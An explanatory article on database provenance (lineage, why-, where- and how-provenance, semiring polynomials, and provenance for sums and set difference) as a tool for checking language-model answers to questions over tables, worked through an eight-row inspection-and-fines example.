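# Formal data provenance as a way to check language model answers

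## How a language model answers a question from a database

Data provenance is a record of which source data produced a result and, in some forms, how. For results that a database computes, researchers have defined provenance exactly, specifying which stored rows a figure depends on and how the computation combined them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer questions from stored data too, but their answers are ordinary sentences with no such record. A provenance record would let a reader trace a figure back to its rows and check it, but whether the database definitions can supply one depends a good deal on how the model arrived at the answer.

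Provenance here concerns the data behind one answer to one question. The word has other uses in AI. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on the provenance of training data, the material a model learned from. Other people use the word for labels or hidden marks that identify an image or video as AI-made.

### A database of eight rows

A relational database keeps its data in tables. In the definition of PostgreSQL's *Concepts*, a page from the manual of a widely used database system, a table is a named collection of rows that all have the same named columns. Suppose a regulator has two tables. Sites lists the places it inspects:

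| Row | site | region |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | Ashford | North |
| s2 | Bexley | North |
| s3 | Corby | South |

Inspections has one row for each visit:

| Row | site | year | result | fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | Ashford | 2025 | fail | 400 |
| i2 | Ashford | 2025 | fail | 600 |
| i3 | Bexley | 2025 | pass | 0 |
| i4 | Corby | 2025 | fail | 500 |
| i5 | Corby | 2024 | fail | 300 |

The labels s1 to i5 are only handles for talking about the rows. The data proper are in the other columns.

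Someone at the regulator now wants to know which regions had a failed inspection in 2025, and what their fines came to. To get this from the database they need a query, an instruction that describes the wanted result, usually in the language SQL. The fines are in one table and the regions in the other, so the query needs a join, which pairs each row of one table with the matching rows of the other (here, those with the same site name). It also needs an aggregate, a function such as a sum, a count or an average, which in the words of PostgreSQL's *Aggregate Functions* "computes a single result from multiple input rows". The whole query is:

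```sql
SELECT Sites.region, SUM(Inspections.fine) AS total_fine
FROM Sites JOIN Inspections ON Sites.site = Inspections.site
WHERE Inspections.year = 2025 AND Inspections.result = 'fail'
GROUP BY Sites.region;
```

The join gives five pairs of rows: s1 with i1, s1 with i2, s2 with i3, s3 with i4, and s3 with i5. The WHERE line keeps only the pairs that record a failure in 2025, which removes Bexley's pass (i3) and Corby's older fine (i5). GROUP BY sorts the remaining three pairs by region, and SUM adds up the fines within each region:

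| region | total_fine |
|---|---|
| North | 1,000 |
| South | 500 |

According to PostgreSQL's *Joins Between Tables*, a real system usually uses a faster method than comparing every possible pair of rows, but the user gets the same result.

The order of the rows does not affect these totals, but a missing row can change them greatly. If Sites had no entry for Ashford, the join would omit i1 and i2 because they would have no matching row, and the North would be missing from the result without any error message.

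With eight rows, anyone can trace the figures by eye. The North's 1,000 depends on i1 and i2, and also on s1, because only s1 places Ashford in the North. The formal kinds of provenance make this tracing precise for queries and tables too large to inspect, and they differ in what a trace contains.

### What the model contributes

Most people who want answers from a database do not write SQL, and the most obvious job for a language model is to write it for them. This is text-to-SQL, the translation of a question in ordinary language into a database query. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, define the task formally. Given a question $q$ and a schema $S$ (the list of tables and their columns), the system looks for the most probable query:

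$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$$

They then add a requirement that is not in the formula: running $\hat{Q}$ must give the answer that the question implied. This matters to anyone relying on the output, because the likeliest query given the wording can still compute something else.

Parts of the regulator's question are easy to translate. "Failed" becomes a condition on the result column, "2025" a condition on the year, and "what their fines came to" a sum. The question doesn't specify a join, so the model has to work out from the schema that regions and fines are in different tables and that the site name connects them.

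People also want more than translation into SQL. Biswal, Patel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Text2SQL is Not Enough* that models offer two things that a database lacks. One is the ability to interpret text, such as judging which reviews of a product are positive. The other is general knowledge, such as which customers are retailers when a question asks about sales in the "retail vertical" and no column records this. The database provides current data and exact computation at scale, which they describe as a weak point of language models.

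### Writing a query or reading the rows

There are two ways to put a model and a database together, and what provenance can offer differs sharply between them.

In the query-writing design, the model writes a query, the database runs it, and the model phrases the result as a sentence. Biswal and colleagues write these steps as three functions. The first turns a request $R$ into a query $Q$, the second turns $Q$ into a table of results $T$, and the third turns $R$ and $T$ into an answer $A$. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a system of this kind that OpenAI runs for its own staff. The system, built on GPT-5.2, searches about 70,000 datasets for the right tables, writes and runs SQL, and reports its findings in prose. The datasets hold more than 600 petabytes, which is too much to fit in a prompt.

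In the row-reading design, the rows go into the model's prompt as text, next to the question, and the model writes its answer directly, without a query. This would very probably work for the regulator's eight rows, because a current model would easily add 400 and 600. Sometimes it is the only option, because the source is not in tables. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) takes its main example from a project in which journalists build a database of police use of force. The journalists want the names of the officers involved, but an SQL condition cannot find them because they are somewhere in the text of the case files, one of which is 35 pages long.

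When a model answers by reading a table, nothing forces it to use every row or copy each value correctly. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models cite a value that does not match the table or leave out rows that the task requires. On a standard set of table questions, 14% of the responses from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, contained at least one such error. Explicitly telling the model not to miscite or omit anything lowered this only to 12.5%. The best model tested, gpt-oss-20b, had a rate of 5.7%. These models are all small by current standards, and larger ones in the same family did better, so the rates are a poor guide to the strongest systems. Nearly half of the flawed Qwen3-8B responses still reached the correct final answer, so a check of the final answer alone would have missed their errors.

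Models make more mistakes when the input is longer. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) asks models to label each short text in a long list, then count or compare the labels. Each step is trivial, yet most models scored below 50% once the input reached about 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They had more trouble finding and combining the relevant items than labelling them. Newer models probably do better, but SUM and GROUP BY do this kind of work without error on tables of any size.

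Row order can affect a model, though it cannot affect the regulator's totals in SQL. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested 60 questions over tables with known data errors, changing only the position of the faulty rows. GPT-5 Mini, reading the table directly, spotted all the relevant faulty rows in 44% of cases when they were near the top and in 61% when they were near the bottom. The two other models in the study showed the same pattern.

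A model that writes code avoids much of this. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison on 1,200 aggregation tasks in which a Qwen model wrote a Python program for each task and a separate executor ran it. Every answer was right, but the model produced about 1,260 tokens of output per task, compared with about two for a method that keeps a compact running aggregate on the model's side. For provenance, such a program belongs with the query-writing design because the computation happens outside the model, in a form that someone can inspect and rerun.

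The main reason to distinguish the two designs is that only one produces a query that can be inspected. A query has an exact meaning, so one can define exactly which rows its result depends on. When a model reads the rows itself, there is only a prompt and an answer, so the database definitions of provenance, which apply to queries, cannot be used.

Real systems often mix the designs. Biswal and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise the reviews of the highest-grossing romance film considered a "classic". The database filters by genre and ranks by revenue, but no column records which films are classics, so the query calls a language model to judge each title. A query step that a model carries out is called a semantic operator. A model then reads the reviews and writes the summary. A user who sees only the summary cannot tell which steps the database computed exactly and which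 depended on a model's interpretation.

### Three links and an overseer

In the query-writing design, the final sentence is right only if the query correctly expresses the question, the result is correct for that query, and the sentence accurately reports the result.

The link from question to query fails when the model writes SQL for a different question. If it omits the condition on the year, the regulator's database will return 800 for the South instead of 500, without an error, because the query is valid. Xu and colleagues warn that common mistakes in joins and filters "can silently invalidate results". Dave and colleagues report a best published score of 81.67% on BIRD, a demanding benchmark with 95 real-world databases. The score is the share of questions for which the generated query returned the expected result. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) cites recent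 audits that found substantial annotation errors in BIRD, which make the score less reliable.

The link from query to result is the most reliable, because a mature database system runs the query. It can still fail if the software between the database and the model passes on only the first hundred rows of a long result, or if the tables have changed since the query ran. A false entry makes the total wrong without breaking this link, as when an inspector types 400 for a fine of 4,000.

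The link from result to sentence fails when the model misreports what the database returned. It might swap the two regions, or add that the North's fines were high "because of repeated safety violations", which no row in either table supports. In a similar test, Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B describe tables, and 18% of its descriptions miscited or omitted table content. The regulator's result has only two rows and two numbers, so the risk must be far lower. The risk grows with the size of the result and with how freely the model can write about it.

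The formal definitions of provenance apply to the link from query to result, which needs the least checking. But a list of the rows behind a figure can also expose mistakes in the other links. For example, a reader who sees i5, dated 2024, among the rows behind the South's 800 has a good chance of noticing that the query ignored the year.

An overseer is the person or program that must decide whether to accept an answer. The journalists with the police files are overseers, and so is an OpenAI employee who has a figure from the data agent and little time to check it before a meeting. A program acts as the overseer when OpenAI tests its agent. It runs the generated SQL and compares the output with that of a query an expert wrote by hand, but this works only for questions that somebody has already answered correctly.

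Overseers want to know whether a particular answer is right, and Lin and colleagues point out that a model's overall accuracy, however high, does not settle that. Redoing the work to check an answer is usually impractical. The police project covers more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages, and its journalists often had to read each document in full to be sure of an answer. An engineer's keyword search cut the reviewing time to a seventh, but it flagged many irrelevant passages and missed relevant ones. Showing overseers the query is of limited help, even if they can read SQL. One statement that Xu and colleagues reproduce runs to more than 180 lines, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether it joins the right tables. Their agent summarises its assumptions next to each answer and links to the underlying query results, so that users can inspect the data themselves.

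For the regulator's question, a useful link would lead from the words "the North was fined 1,000" to rows i1, i2 and s1. An official about to publish that figure would also want assurance that the total includes every failed inspection in the North, which a list of the contributing rows cannot give.

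## Four definitions of provenance for a database query

A list of rows such as i1, i2 and s1 does not show whether the result needed every row, how the query combined them, or which cell supplied the word "North". Database researchers have defined three more kinds of provenance, one for each of these.

All four kinds are easiest to see on a query without a sum, because totals need extra definitions. So leave out the fines for now and ask only which regions had a failed inspection in 2025:

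```sql
SELECT DISTINCT Sites.region
FROM Sites JOIN Inspections ON Sites.site = Inspections.site
WHERE Inspections.year = 2025 AND Inspections.result = 'fail';
```

The result has two rows, North and South. Ashford failed twice, so "North" would appear twice if the word DISTINCT did not remove duplicates.

Database theorists break such a query into operations. After the join, a selection keeps the pairs that meet the WHERE conditions, and a projection keeps only the region column and merges identical rows. Join, selection and projection, together with union (which pools the rows of two tables) and the renaming of columns, make up positive relational algebra. These queries never depend on the absence of a row, so new data can add rows to the result but cannot remove any. The main theorems about the four definitions hold for positive relational algebra, which does not include sums or negation.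 Those need separate treatment.

### Lineage: which rows contributed

Lineage is the set of all source rows that contributed to a result row. Cui, Widom and Wiener (2000), in *Tracing the lineage of view data in a warehousing environment*, defined it for data warehouses, which store results computed from other databases. They wanted to trace a given warehouse item to the source items that produced it, and the hard part was defining "produced" precisely.

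Their definition, as Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009) restate it in *Provenance in Databases*, begins with a single operation. The lineage of a result row is the largest set of input rows that meets two conditions. First, running the operation on only these rows must produce that result row and nothing else. Second, running it on any one of these rows together with the chosen rows from the other tables must produce some output. For a query with several operations, one works backwards from the result, one operation at a time, to the source rows.

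For "North", the last operation is the projection. Its input is three joined rows: s1 with i1, s1 with i2, and s3 with i4. The two rows with s1 are the largest set that gives only "North", since the row with s3 gives "South". The selection doesn't change the rows it keeps, so each traces back to itself. Tracing back through the join splits the two rows into their original parts, which gives the lineage {s1, i1, i2}.

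Software can find this set with one extra query. The extra query keeps the original join and WHERE conditions, adds the condition that the region is "North", and returns every column. The software then splits the output back into the two tables. This works for any query made of selections, projections and joins.

Cheney and colleagues also prove that the lineage is always enough to reproduce the result row. If an overseer copies s1, i1 and i2 into an empty database and runs the original query, it must return "North". If it doesn't, the reported lineage is wrong. The check will not catch surplus rows, since the query would still return "North" if someone had added i5 to the set.

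Lineage doesn't show whether a result needs every row in its set, which matters when someone disputes one of those rows. One failure is enough to put a region on the list, so the North would still be there if either i1 or i2 were removed, but not if both were. Its lineage, {s1, i1, i2}, looks as if all three rows have to be true.

### Why- and where-provenance

Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, closed this gap with the idea of a witness. A witness for a result row is any part of the database on which the query still returns that row. The whole database is a witness, and so is the lineage. For "North", a witness is any selection of rows that includes s1 and at least one of i1 and i2, so 96 of the 256 possible selections from the eight rows are witnesses. Most of them contain rows unrelated to the North.

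Why-provenance keeps only the witnesses that the query puts together. A stored row has one witness, itself. A join combines each witness from one side with each witness from the other, while projection and union pool the witnesses of the rows they merge. The why-provenance of "North" is therefore {{s1, i1}, {s1, i2}}, and either set is enough on its own to produce "North".

Cheney and colleagues prove that every witness contains at least one of the sets in the why-provenance, so these two small sets represent all 96 witnesses. An overseer can use them to see what would overturn the result. To remove the North from the list, someone would have to discredit at least one row in each set, which here means either s1 or both i1 and i2.

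Where-provenance consists of the source cells, rather than rows, from which the query copied a value. For the word "North", that is the region cell of s1. The inspection rows are not included, although "North" would not be in the result without them. If Bexley had also failed in 2025, the query would have copied the word from the region cells of both s1 and s2.

This record suits someone who doubts the word itself, perhaps because they remember Ashford as a southern site, and wants to know which entry to check. Cheney and colleagues prove that the cells it lists always lie in rows of the lineage. A lineage row need not supply any copied value, however. If the query computes a number, such as a total, the record lists no cell for it.

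### How-provenance and the semiring rules

Why-provenance shows which rows work together, but not how often the query used a row or how many ways it had of reaching the result. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, record this too, by treating each source row as a variable and letting the query build an algebraic expression from the variables. For "North" the expression is

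s1·i1 + s1·i2

Multiplication means that the query used rows together, and addition means that there were alternative ways to get the same result. The expression therefore means Ashford's entry together with the first failure, or Ashford's entry together with the second.

Green and colleagues noticed that work in four areas used nearly the same calculation. Research on incomplete databases, probabilistic databases, tables with duplicate rows and lineage attached labels to rows and combined the labels with two operations as a query ran. Only the meaning of the operations differed. The common structure is a commutative semiring, which is a set with an addition, a multiplication and two special elements, 0 and 1. The order and grouping of terms make no difference in either operation, and multiplication distributes over addition. Adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by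 0 gives 0. A semiring need not have subtraction. The whole numbers from 0 upwards are a familiar example.

Write $R(t)$ for the label of row $t$ in table $R$, with $R(t) = 0$ for any row that is not in the table. Each operation then has one rule:

| Operation | Label of row $t$ in the result |
|---|---|
| Selection | $R(t) \cdot P(t)$, where $P(t)$ is 1 if $t$ meets the condition and 0 if not |
| Projection | the sum of $R(t')$ over all rows $t'$ that agree with $t$ on the columns kept |
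| Join | $R_1(t_1) \cdot R_2(t_2)$, where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the rows that make up $t$ |
| Union | $R_1(t) + R_2(t)$ |

Renaming a column leaves the labels alone.

In the regulator's query, the join produces five rows with the labels s1·i1, s1·i2, s2·i3, s3·i4 and s3·i5. The selection multiplies the labels of Bexley's pass and Corby's 2024 failure by 0, which removes them, and multiplies the other three by 1. The projection then adds the labels within each region, giving s1·i1 + s1·i2 for the North and s3·i4 for the South.

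A theorem by Green and colleagues leaves little room for rules other than these. When databases rearrange a query to run faster, they rely on certain laws, such as that the order of joins does not matter and that joins distribute over unions. Green and colleagues prove that the standard laws of this kind hold for labelled tables if and only if the labels form a commutative semiring. So a database can reorder the joins, or filter the rows earlier, without changing the polynomial. Their list leaves out the familiar law that joining a table with itself gives back the same table. That law already fails for ordinary tables with duplicates, because the self-join multiplies the copies.

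Negation is harder to handle. Grädel and Tannen (2019), in *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games*, call the restriction to positive queries, which exclude negation, a main limitation of the semiring approach in databases. Recursion, in which a rule applies repeatedly to its own output, is easier to handle. It can give a row infinitely many derivations, and in that case Green and colleagues replace the polynomial with an infinite series.

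### From the polynomial to the other forms

The polynomial is the most general label that follows the semiring rules, in this sense: if each source row is given a value from another commutative semiring, exactly one homomorphism extends that assignment to all polynomials. A homomorphism is a map that preserves 0, 1, sums and products. This one replaces each variable with its row's value and calculates the result with the other semiring's addition and multiplication.

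Green and colleagues prove that substituting values into the polynomial gives the same label as running the query on those values from the start. A positive query therefore needs to run only once, and any information that a semiring could have recorded about it can be recovered from the polynomial afterwards.

The regulator's polynomial is too simple to show everything that the simpler forms lose. An example from Green and colleagues shows more. Their table has three rows, labelled p, r and s, and their query joins the table with itself in two ways. One of the result rows gets the polynomial 2r² + rs. The query reached that row in three ways, two of which used r twice and one of which used r with s. Green (2011), in *Containment of Conjunctive Queries on Annotated Relations*, works out what is left of it in a whole hierarchy of semirings:

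| Record | What it discards | Example row | "North" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | nothing | 2r² + rs | s1·i1 + s1·i2 |
| Boolean polynomial | coefficients | r² + rs | s1·i1 + s1·i2 |
| Trio lineage | exponents | 2r + rs | s1·i1 + s1·i2 |
| Why-provenance | coefficients and exponents | {{r}, {r, s}} | {{s1, i1}, {s1, i2}} |
| Minimal why-provenance | also any set that contains a smaller one | {{r}} | {{s1, i1}, {s1, i2}} |
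| Lineage | coefficients, exponents and grouping | {r, s} | {s1, i1, i2} |

(Trio is a database system for uncertain data.) To get why-provenance, one replaces each variable with a collection containing one single-row set, then treats addition as pooling the collections and multiplication as merging every set on one side with every set on the other. For lineage, both operations become set union, with a special value for absent rows. *Provenance Semirings* uses the name "why-provenance" for what other papers call lineage.

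Reducing a polynomial to lineage can discard information that matters. Another row in the same result has the polynomial 2s² + rs, and its lineage is also {r, s}. The earlier row can be derived from r alone and this one from s alone, so a person who distrusts s should drop only this one, but couldn't identify it from the lineage.

Exponents matter less often. *Query By Provenance* (Deutch and Gilad, 2016) gives an example in which the source rows are border crossings and the query looks for trips. One trip goes from Argentina through Brazil and Bolivia, back to Argentina and on to Brazil again. It uses the crossing from Argentina to Brazil twice, so that crossing appears squared in the polynomial. Why-provenance includes all the crossings but does not show that one was used twice.

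Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic (2018), in *PUG*, prefer simpler kinds of provenance when they are enough to answer the user's question, because they are easier to interpret and faster to compute. In their example, a user wants to know which web pages supplied the train connections behind an answer, and lineage is enough for that.

Where-provenance does not fit into this hierarchy. Cheney and colleagues demonstrate this with a one-row table whose columns A and B both hold the value 1, and a query that swaps the two column names. The output row and its label in every semiring are identical to the input's, but the 1 under A now comes from the cell under B. Semiring labels apply to whole rows, so they cannot show which column a value came from. A system that needs links to individual cells has to record them in addition to the polynomial.

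### Using the polynomial to test a result

In a 2007 talk, Green and colleagues gave two practical reasons for their interest in provenance, both from a project on sharing data between organisations. They wanted to decide which results to trust and to work out how deleting source data affects a result. Someone overseeing a language model has much the same needs.

Suppose that Ashford successfully appeals against its first failed inspection and the regulator deletes i1. Setting i1 to 0 in s1·i1 + s1·i2 leaves s1·i2, which is not 0, so "North" stays in the result. Setting s1 to 0, or both i1 and i2 to 0, gives 0, so "North" disappears. Setting variables to 0 is a homomorphism, so what remains is exactly the polynomial that the query would produce on the reduced database, and nobody has to run the query again.

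The test covers only deletions. If an inspector adds a failed 2025 inspection at Bexley, the North gains a derivation that the old polynomial could not contain. Correcting an entry amounts to deleting it and adding a new one, and the polynomial accounts only for the deletion. The test also checks only whether "North" belongs in the result. Without i1, the North's total fine would fall from 1,000 to 600, but tracking that change requires the provenance of sums.

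An overseer may also want to know how fragile a result is, meaning the smallest number of wrong rows that would overturn it. For "North" that number is one, because both products contain s1. A single mistake in Ashford's region would undo the result, even though two failed inspections support it. Checking the effect of a given deletion is easy, but Cheney and colleagues report that finding the smallest deletion that removes a result row is NP-hard for queries that combine joins with projections or unions. No known method is therefore fast in every case.

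Other semirings turn the same polynomial into answers to other questions. Grädel and Tannen list several, for counting, cost, confidence and security clearance. The values in this table are invented for the regulator's rows:

| What the overseer wants to know | Values for s1, i1, i2 | Addition becomes | Multiplication becomes | Result for "North" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a derivation from trusted rows only? | yes, no, yes | or | and | yes |
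| How many derivations are there? | 1, 1, 1 | addition | multiplication | 2 |
| How reliable is the best derivation? | 1, 0.9, 0.6 | the larger | multiplication | 0.9 |
| How quickly could someone verify it? | 1, 30 and 5 minutes | the smaller | addition | 6 minutes |
| What clearance does a reader need? | public, secret, confidential | the lower | the higher | confidential |

In the last line, a derivation requires the highest clearance that any of its rows requires, and the reader needs access to only one derivation. An official with confidential clearance may therefore see "North" in the result, because it can be derived using i2 without the secret i1. An overseer can use the line about time to plan the work, checking Ashford's region and the second inspection and skipping the slow one.

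The 0.9 is the score of the best single derivation, not the probability that the North had a failed inspection. If the region is certain and the two inspection records are right or wrong independently, that probability is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.96. Evaluating the polynomial with ordinary addition would give 1.5, which cannot be a probability. Trio avoids this error by treating the expression as a logical formula, "s1 and (i1 or i2)", and calculating the probability that the formula is true.

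The theorem guarantees only that the calculation is correct, so if the 0.9 is a guess about how careful an inspector was, the result is also a guess.

### Equivalent queries can have different provenance

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same rows on every possible database. One might expect them to have the same provenance as well, since they answer the same question. They often don't. Here is a clumsier version of the regulator's query, with a second, unnecessary join to Inspections:

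```sql
SELECT DISTINCT Sites.region
FROM Sites
JOIN Inspections a ON Sites.site = a.site
JOIN Inspections b ON Sites.site = b.site
WHERE a.year = 2025 AND a.result = 'fail';
```

The extra join asks for some inspection at the same site, of any year and with any result. A site that failed in 2025 always has one, namely the failure itself, so the result never changes. For the South, however, the join also brings in i5, Corby's failure from 2024:

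| Record for "South" | Original query | With the extra join |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | {s3, i4} | {s3, i4, i5} |
| Why-provenance | {{s3, i4}} | {{s3, i4}, {s3, i4, i5}} |
| Minimal why-provenance | {{s3, i4}} | {{s3, i4}} |
| How-provenance | s3·i4 | s3·i4² + s3·i4·i5 |
| Where-provenance | region cell of s3 | region cell of s3 |

This would mislead a reviewer who treats i5 as a sign that the query ignored the year. Here the query is correct and the row is harmless, but the reviewer can't tell that from the lineage alone.

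Minimal why-provenance avoids the problem by keeping only the sets from which no input row can be removed without losing the result row. Cheney and colleagues prove that these are exactly the minimal witnesses in the whole database, however the query is written, so equivalent positive queries always have the same minimal sets. An overseer with two differently written queries for the same question, say from two runs of a language model, should compare the minimal sets and expect the polynomials to differ. The minimal sets are not a full substitute, because the lineage cannot be computed from them. In the table, the two queries have the same minimal sets but different lineages.

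Some tests on the polynomial give the same result when the query is rewritten in an equivalent form, and others do not. Suppose i4 has a confidence of 0.8, i5 has 0.3 and s3 has 1. The original query gives "South" a score of 0.8. The version with the extra join uses i4 twice and gives it 0.64, although the evidence is the same. The number of derivations also changes, from one to two. Green and colleagues prove that equivalent queries built from joins, equality conditions, projections and unions always give the same result if the labels form a distributive lattice. In such a lattice, using a row twice is the same as using it once, and a derivation that needs extra rows adds nothing to one that does without them. Yes-or-no trust and clearance levels both meet this condition, as does a confidence score that takes the weakest row in a derivation instead of multiplying. That score is 0.8 for both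 queries, so it is the better choice for an overseer who cannot control how a query is written.

The region cell stayed the same in the table, but a smaller edit than an extra join can change where-provenance. If the regulator asks for the names of the failed sites, the query can select the site column from either Sites or Inspections. The join condition makes the two columns equal, so the answers are identical, but the first version copies "Ashford" from s1 and the second copies it from i1 and i2.

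DBNotes, a system that carries users' notes on cells through to query results, has a setting that removes this dependence by combining the cells from all equivalent queries. There are infinitely many equivalent queries, but Cheney and colleagues report a proof that a finite set of them is enough. However, the setting can lead someone following links to irrelevant cells. A query equivalent to the regulator's could match Sites with itself by region and copy "North" from any northern site. The combined record for "North" would then include the region cell of Bexley, which passed its inspection.

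Equivalent queries can differ in row-level provenance only when at least one of them uses the same table more than once. Green studies conjunctive queries, which consist of joins, equality conditions and a choice of columns. He proves that if two of them are equivalent and neither uses a table twice, they are the same query except for variable names and the order of the parts, so all their semiring provenance is the same too. In *CQs with Equations and Disequations*, Badia, Noguera and colleagues (2025) say that how to compare conjunctive queries on labelled data has been well understood since Green's work, and they are extending the comparison to conditions such as "not equal". The regulator's original query names each table once, so any other conjunctive query that does so and always returns the same regions must give "North" the polynomial s1·i1 + s1·i2.

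## Provenance for totals and for things that are absent

The polynomial s1·i1 + s1·i2 shows why the North belongs in the regulator's result, but it does not contain the amount of any fine. Many database queries ask for amounts, such as totals, counts and averages. Others check for an absence, such as a site having no failed inspections. Neither kind of query belongs to positive relational algebra, because a new row can make an existing result false, as when another fine changes the total or a site with no failed inspections fails one.

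Lineage still works for totals, but it doesn't show what a total would be without one of its rows. Cheney and colleagues report that Cui, Widom and Wiener defined the lineage of an aggregate as all the rows in its group. For the North's total of 1,000, the lineage is again {s1, i1, i2}.

### Totals as unfinished sums

Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen prove in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) that labels on rows cannot solve this. Their proof uses a maximum, but the same problem arises with the regulator's total. If the regulator deletes i1, the result must contain the row "North, 600". That row therefore needs a label that is 0 while i1 is in the table and not 0 once it is deleted. No polynomial has this property, because increasing one of its variables never lowers its value.

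Allowing "not" in the labels would remove the obstacle, but the result would then need a row for every total that some deletion could produce. The North would need three rows: 1,000 for both fines, 600 for "i2 and not i1", and 400 for "i1 and not i2". A region with 30 fines could need more than a billion rows.

Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen instead leave the sum unfinished. Each value stays paired with the label of the row it came from, and the sign ⊗ joins the two. The North's total becomes

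(s1·i1)⊗400 + (s1·i2)⊗600

Such expressions obey a few rules, and mathematicians call the resulting structure a tensor product:

- (a + b)⊗v = a⊗v + b⊗v
- a⊗(v + w) = a⊗v + a⊗w
- 0⊗v = 0 and a⊗0 = 0

With every variable set to 1, the North's expression simplifies to 1⊗1,000, which means 1,000. If Ashford wins its appeal against the first failure, i1 becomes 0 and the first pair disappears, leaving 600. Setting i1 to 2 gives 1,400, the total if an inspector had entered that failure twice. The expression has one pair for each fine, so it grows in line with the data. Substituting values afterwards gives the same result as running the query on the changed table, as it does for polynomials. *Efficient Uncertainty Tracking for Complex Queries with Attribute-level Bounds (extended version)* (2021) explains in the same terms that one has to postpone calculating the total because a substitution may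 change it.

Because the amounts are visible, a reader can also work out the effect of a correction. If the fine of 400 should have been 4,000, the total becomes 4,600. This works only if the correction does not change which rows the query selects.

The North's row in the result also has a label, δ(s1·i1 + s1·i2). δ leaves 0 as it is and turns any larger whole number into 1, since a region gets one row however many fines it has. If the regulator deletes s1, the label becomes 0 and the North disappears from the result instead of staying with a total of 0.

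The method suits any operation in which order and grouping make no difference and some value has no effect, as 0 has none in a sum. Maximum, minimum and product all qualify, and a count is a sum in which each row contributes 1. An average does not qualify. Averaging 400 and 600 gives 500, and averaging that with 0 gives 250, but the average of all three numbers is about 333. A system therefore has to keep a sum and a count and divide at the end. For the average fine over all the North's inspections in 2025, including Bexley's pass, these are

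- sum: (s1·i1)⊗400 + (s1·i2)⊗600 + (s2·i3)⊗0
- count: (s1·i1)⊗1 + (s1·i2)⊗1 + (s2·i3)⊗1

The rule a⊗0 = 0 removes Bexley's pass from the sum, but the pass remains in the count and lowers the average from 500 to 333. A reviewer who saw only the rows behind the sum would therefore miss a row that affects the average. Reproducing an average also doesn't show that someone used the right rows, since i4 alone has the same average fine as i1, i2 and i4 together.

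Some substitutions that are safe in a polynomial go wrong in a sum. If the labels are "yes" and "no", then "yes or yes" is just "yes", and the rules give

yes⊗1,000 = yes⊗500 + yes⊗500 = (yes or yes)⊗500 = yes⊗500

so a total of 1,000 equals a total of 500. An overseer who wants the total from trusted rows only should use 1 and 0 instead. A maximum is safe with either, because the maximum of 500 and 500 is 500. Clearance levels have the same fault as "yes" and "no", and Amsterdamer and colleagues repair it by combining them with whole-number counts. If i1 is secret and i2 confidential, an official with confidential clearance then gets a total of 600 and one with secret clearance gets 1,000. The two could quote different totals in the same meeting, each with correct provenance.

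A query may also filter on a total, for example by asking which regions had fines below 800. The North is not among them now but would be without i1. Its label therefore includes the comparison itself, still undecided:

δ(s1·i1 + s1·i2) · [(s1·i1)⊗400 + (s1·i2)⊗600 < 800]

The bracket becomes 1 or 0 once the variables have values. It is 0 when both fines are present and 1 when i1 is absent.

### A site with no failures

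Now suppose the regulator asks which sites had no failed inspection in 2025:

```sql
SELECT site FROM Sites
EXCEPT
SELECT site FROM Inspections WHERE year = 2025 AND result = 'fail';
```

EXCEPT, SQL's set difference operator, keeps the rows of the first list that are not in the second. Ashford and Corby are in both lists, so the result is Bexley.

It is hard to say which rows support this. Row s2 shows only that Bexley exists. The query discards Bexley's pass, i3, which wouldn't rule out a failure at another visit that year anyway. Under the lineage rule for difference that Cheney and colleagues restate, a result row depends on itself and on the whole second list. Bexley's lineage is therefore {s2, i1, i2, i4}, which is its own entry plus every failure at the other sites.

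Rerunning the query on a few rows no longer proves its result either. That worked for positive queries because adding rows never removes a result, but here adding a row can remove one. If an overseer copies only s1 into an empty database and runs the query above, it returns Ashford, even though Ashford failed twice. So no short list of rows can prove that something is missing, because the list may leave out a row that would disprove it.

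### Three ways to subtract

Researchers have nevertheless tried to add subtraction to the semiring rules. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference*, compare three proposals, including their own. The differences show up when the labels are counts, with a copies of a row in the first list and b in the second:

| Definition | Rule for a − b | 1 − 2 | 2 − 1 | An expected law that can fail |
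|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monus | the smallest c for which a ≤ b + c | 0 | 1 | joins distribute over differences |
| Integer | ordinary subtraction | −1 | 1 | an empty table minus any table is empty |
| Aggregate-based | a if b is 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | R ∪ (S − R) = S ∪ (R − S) |

For Ashford, the subtraction is 1 − 2, because it has one entry in Sites and two failures in 2025. For Corby, it would be 2 − 1 if the query took its first list from Inspections, where Corby has two visits, one of them a failure in 2025. Monus and integer subtraction would then both leave Corby on a list of sites without a failure. The aggregate-based rule would remove it, which is what the regulator wants, because a single failure disqualifies a site.

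All the laws in the last column hold for ordinary tables, with or without duplicates. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen prove that no definition of difference can satisfy all of them for every semiring. For example, with monus and clearance levels, a row can be visible to people with top-secret clearance under one way of writing a query and to nobody under an equivalent way. Labelling each row with the set of clearance levels allowed to see it avoids the problem but makes the labels larger. The confidence score that takes the weakest row in a derivation breaks the same law, so equivalent queries are guaranteed to give the same score only if they are positive, meaning they contain no difference.

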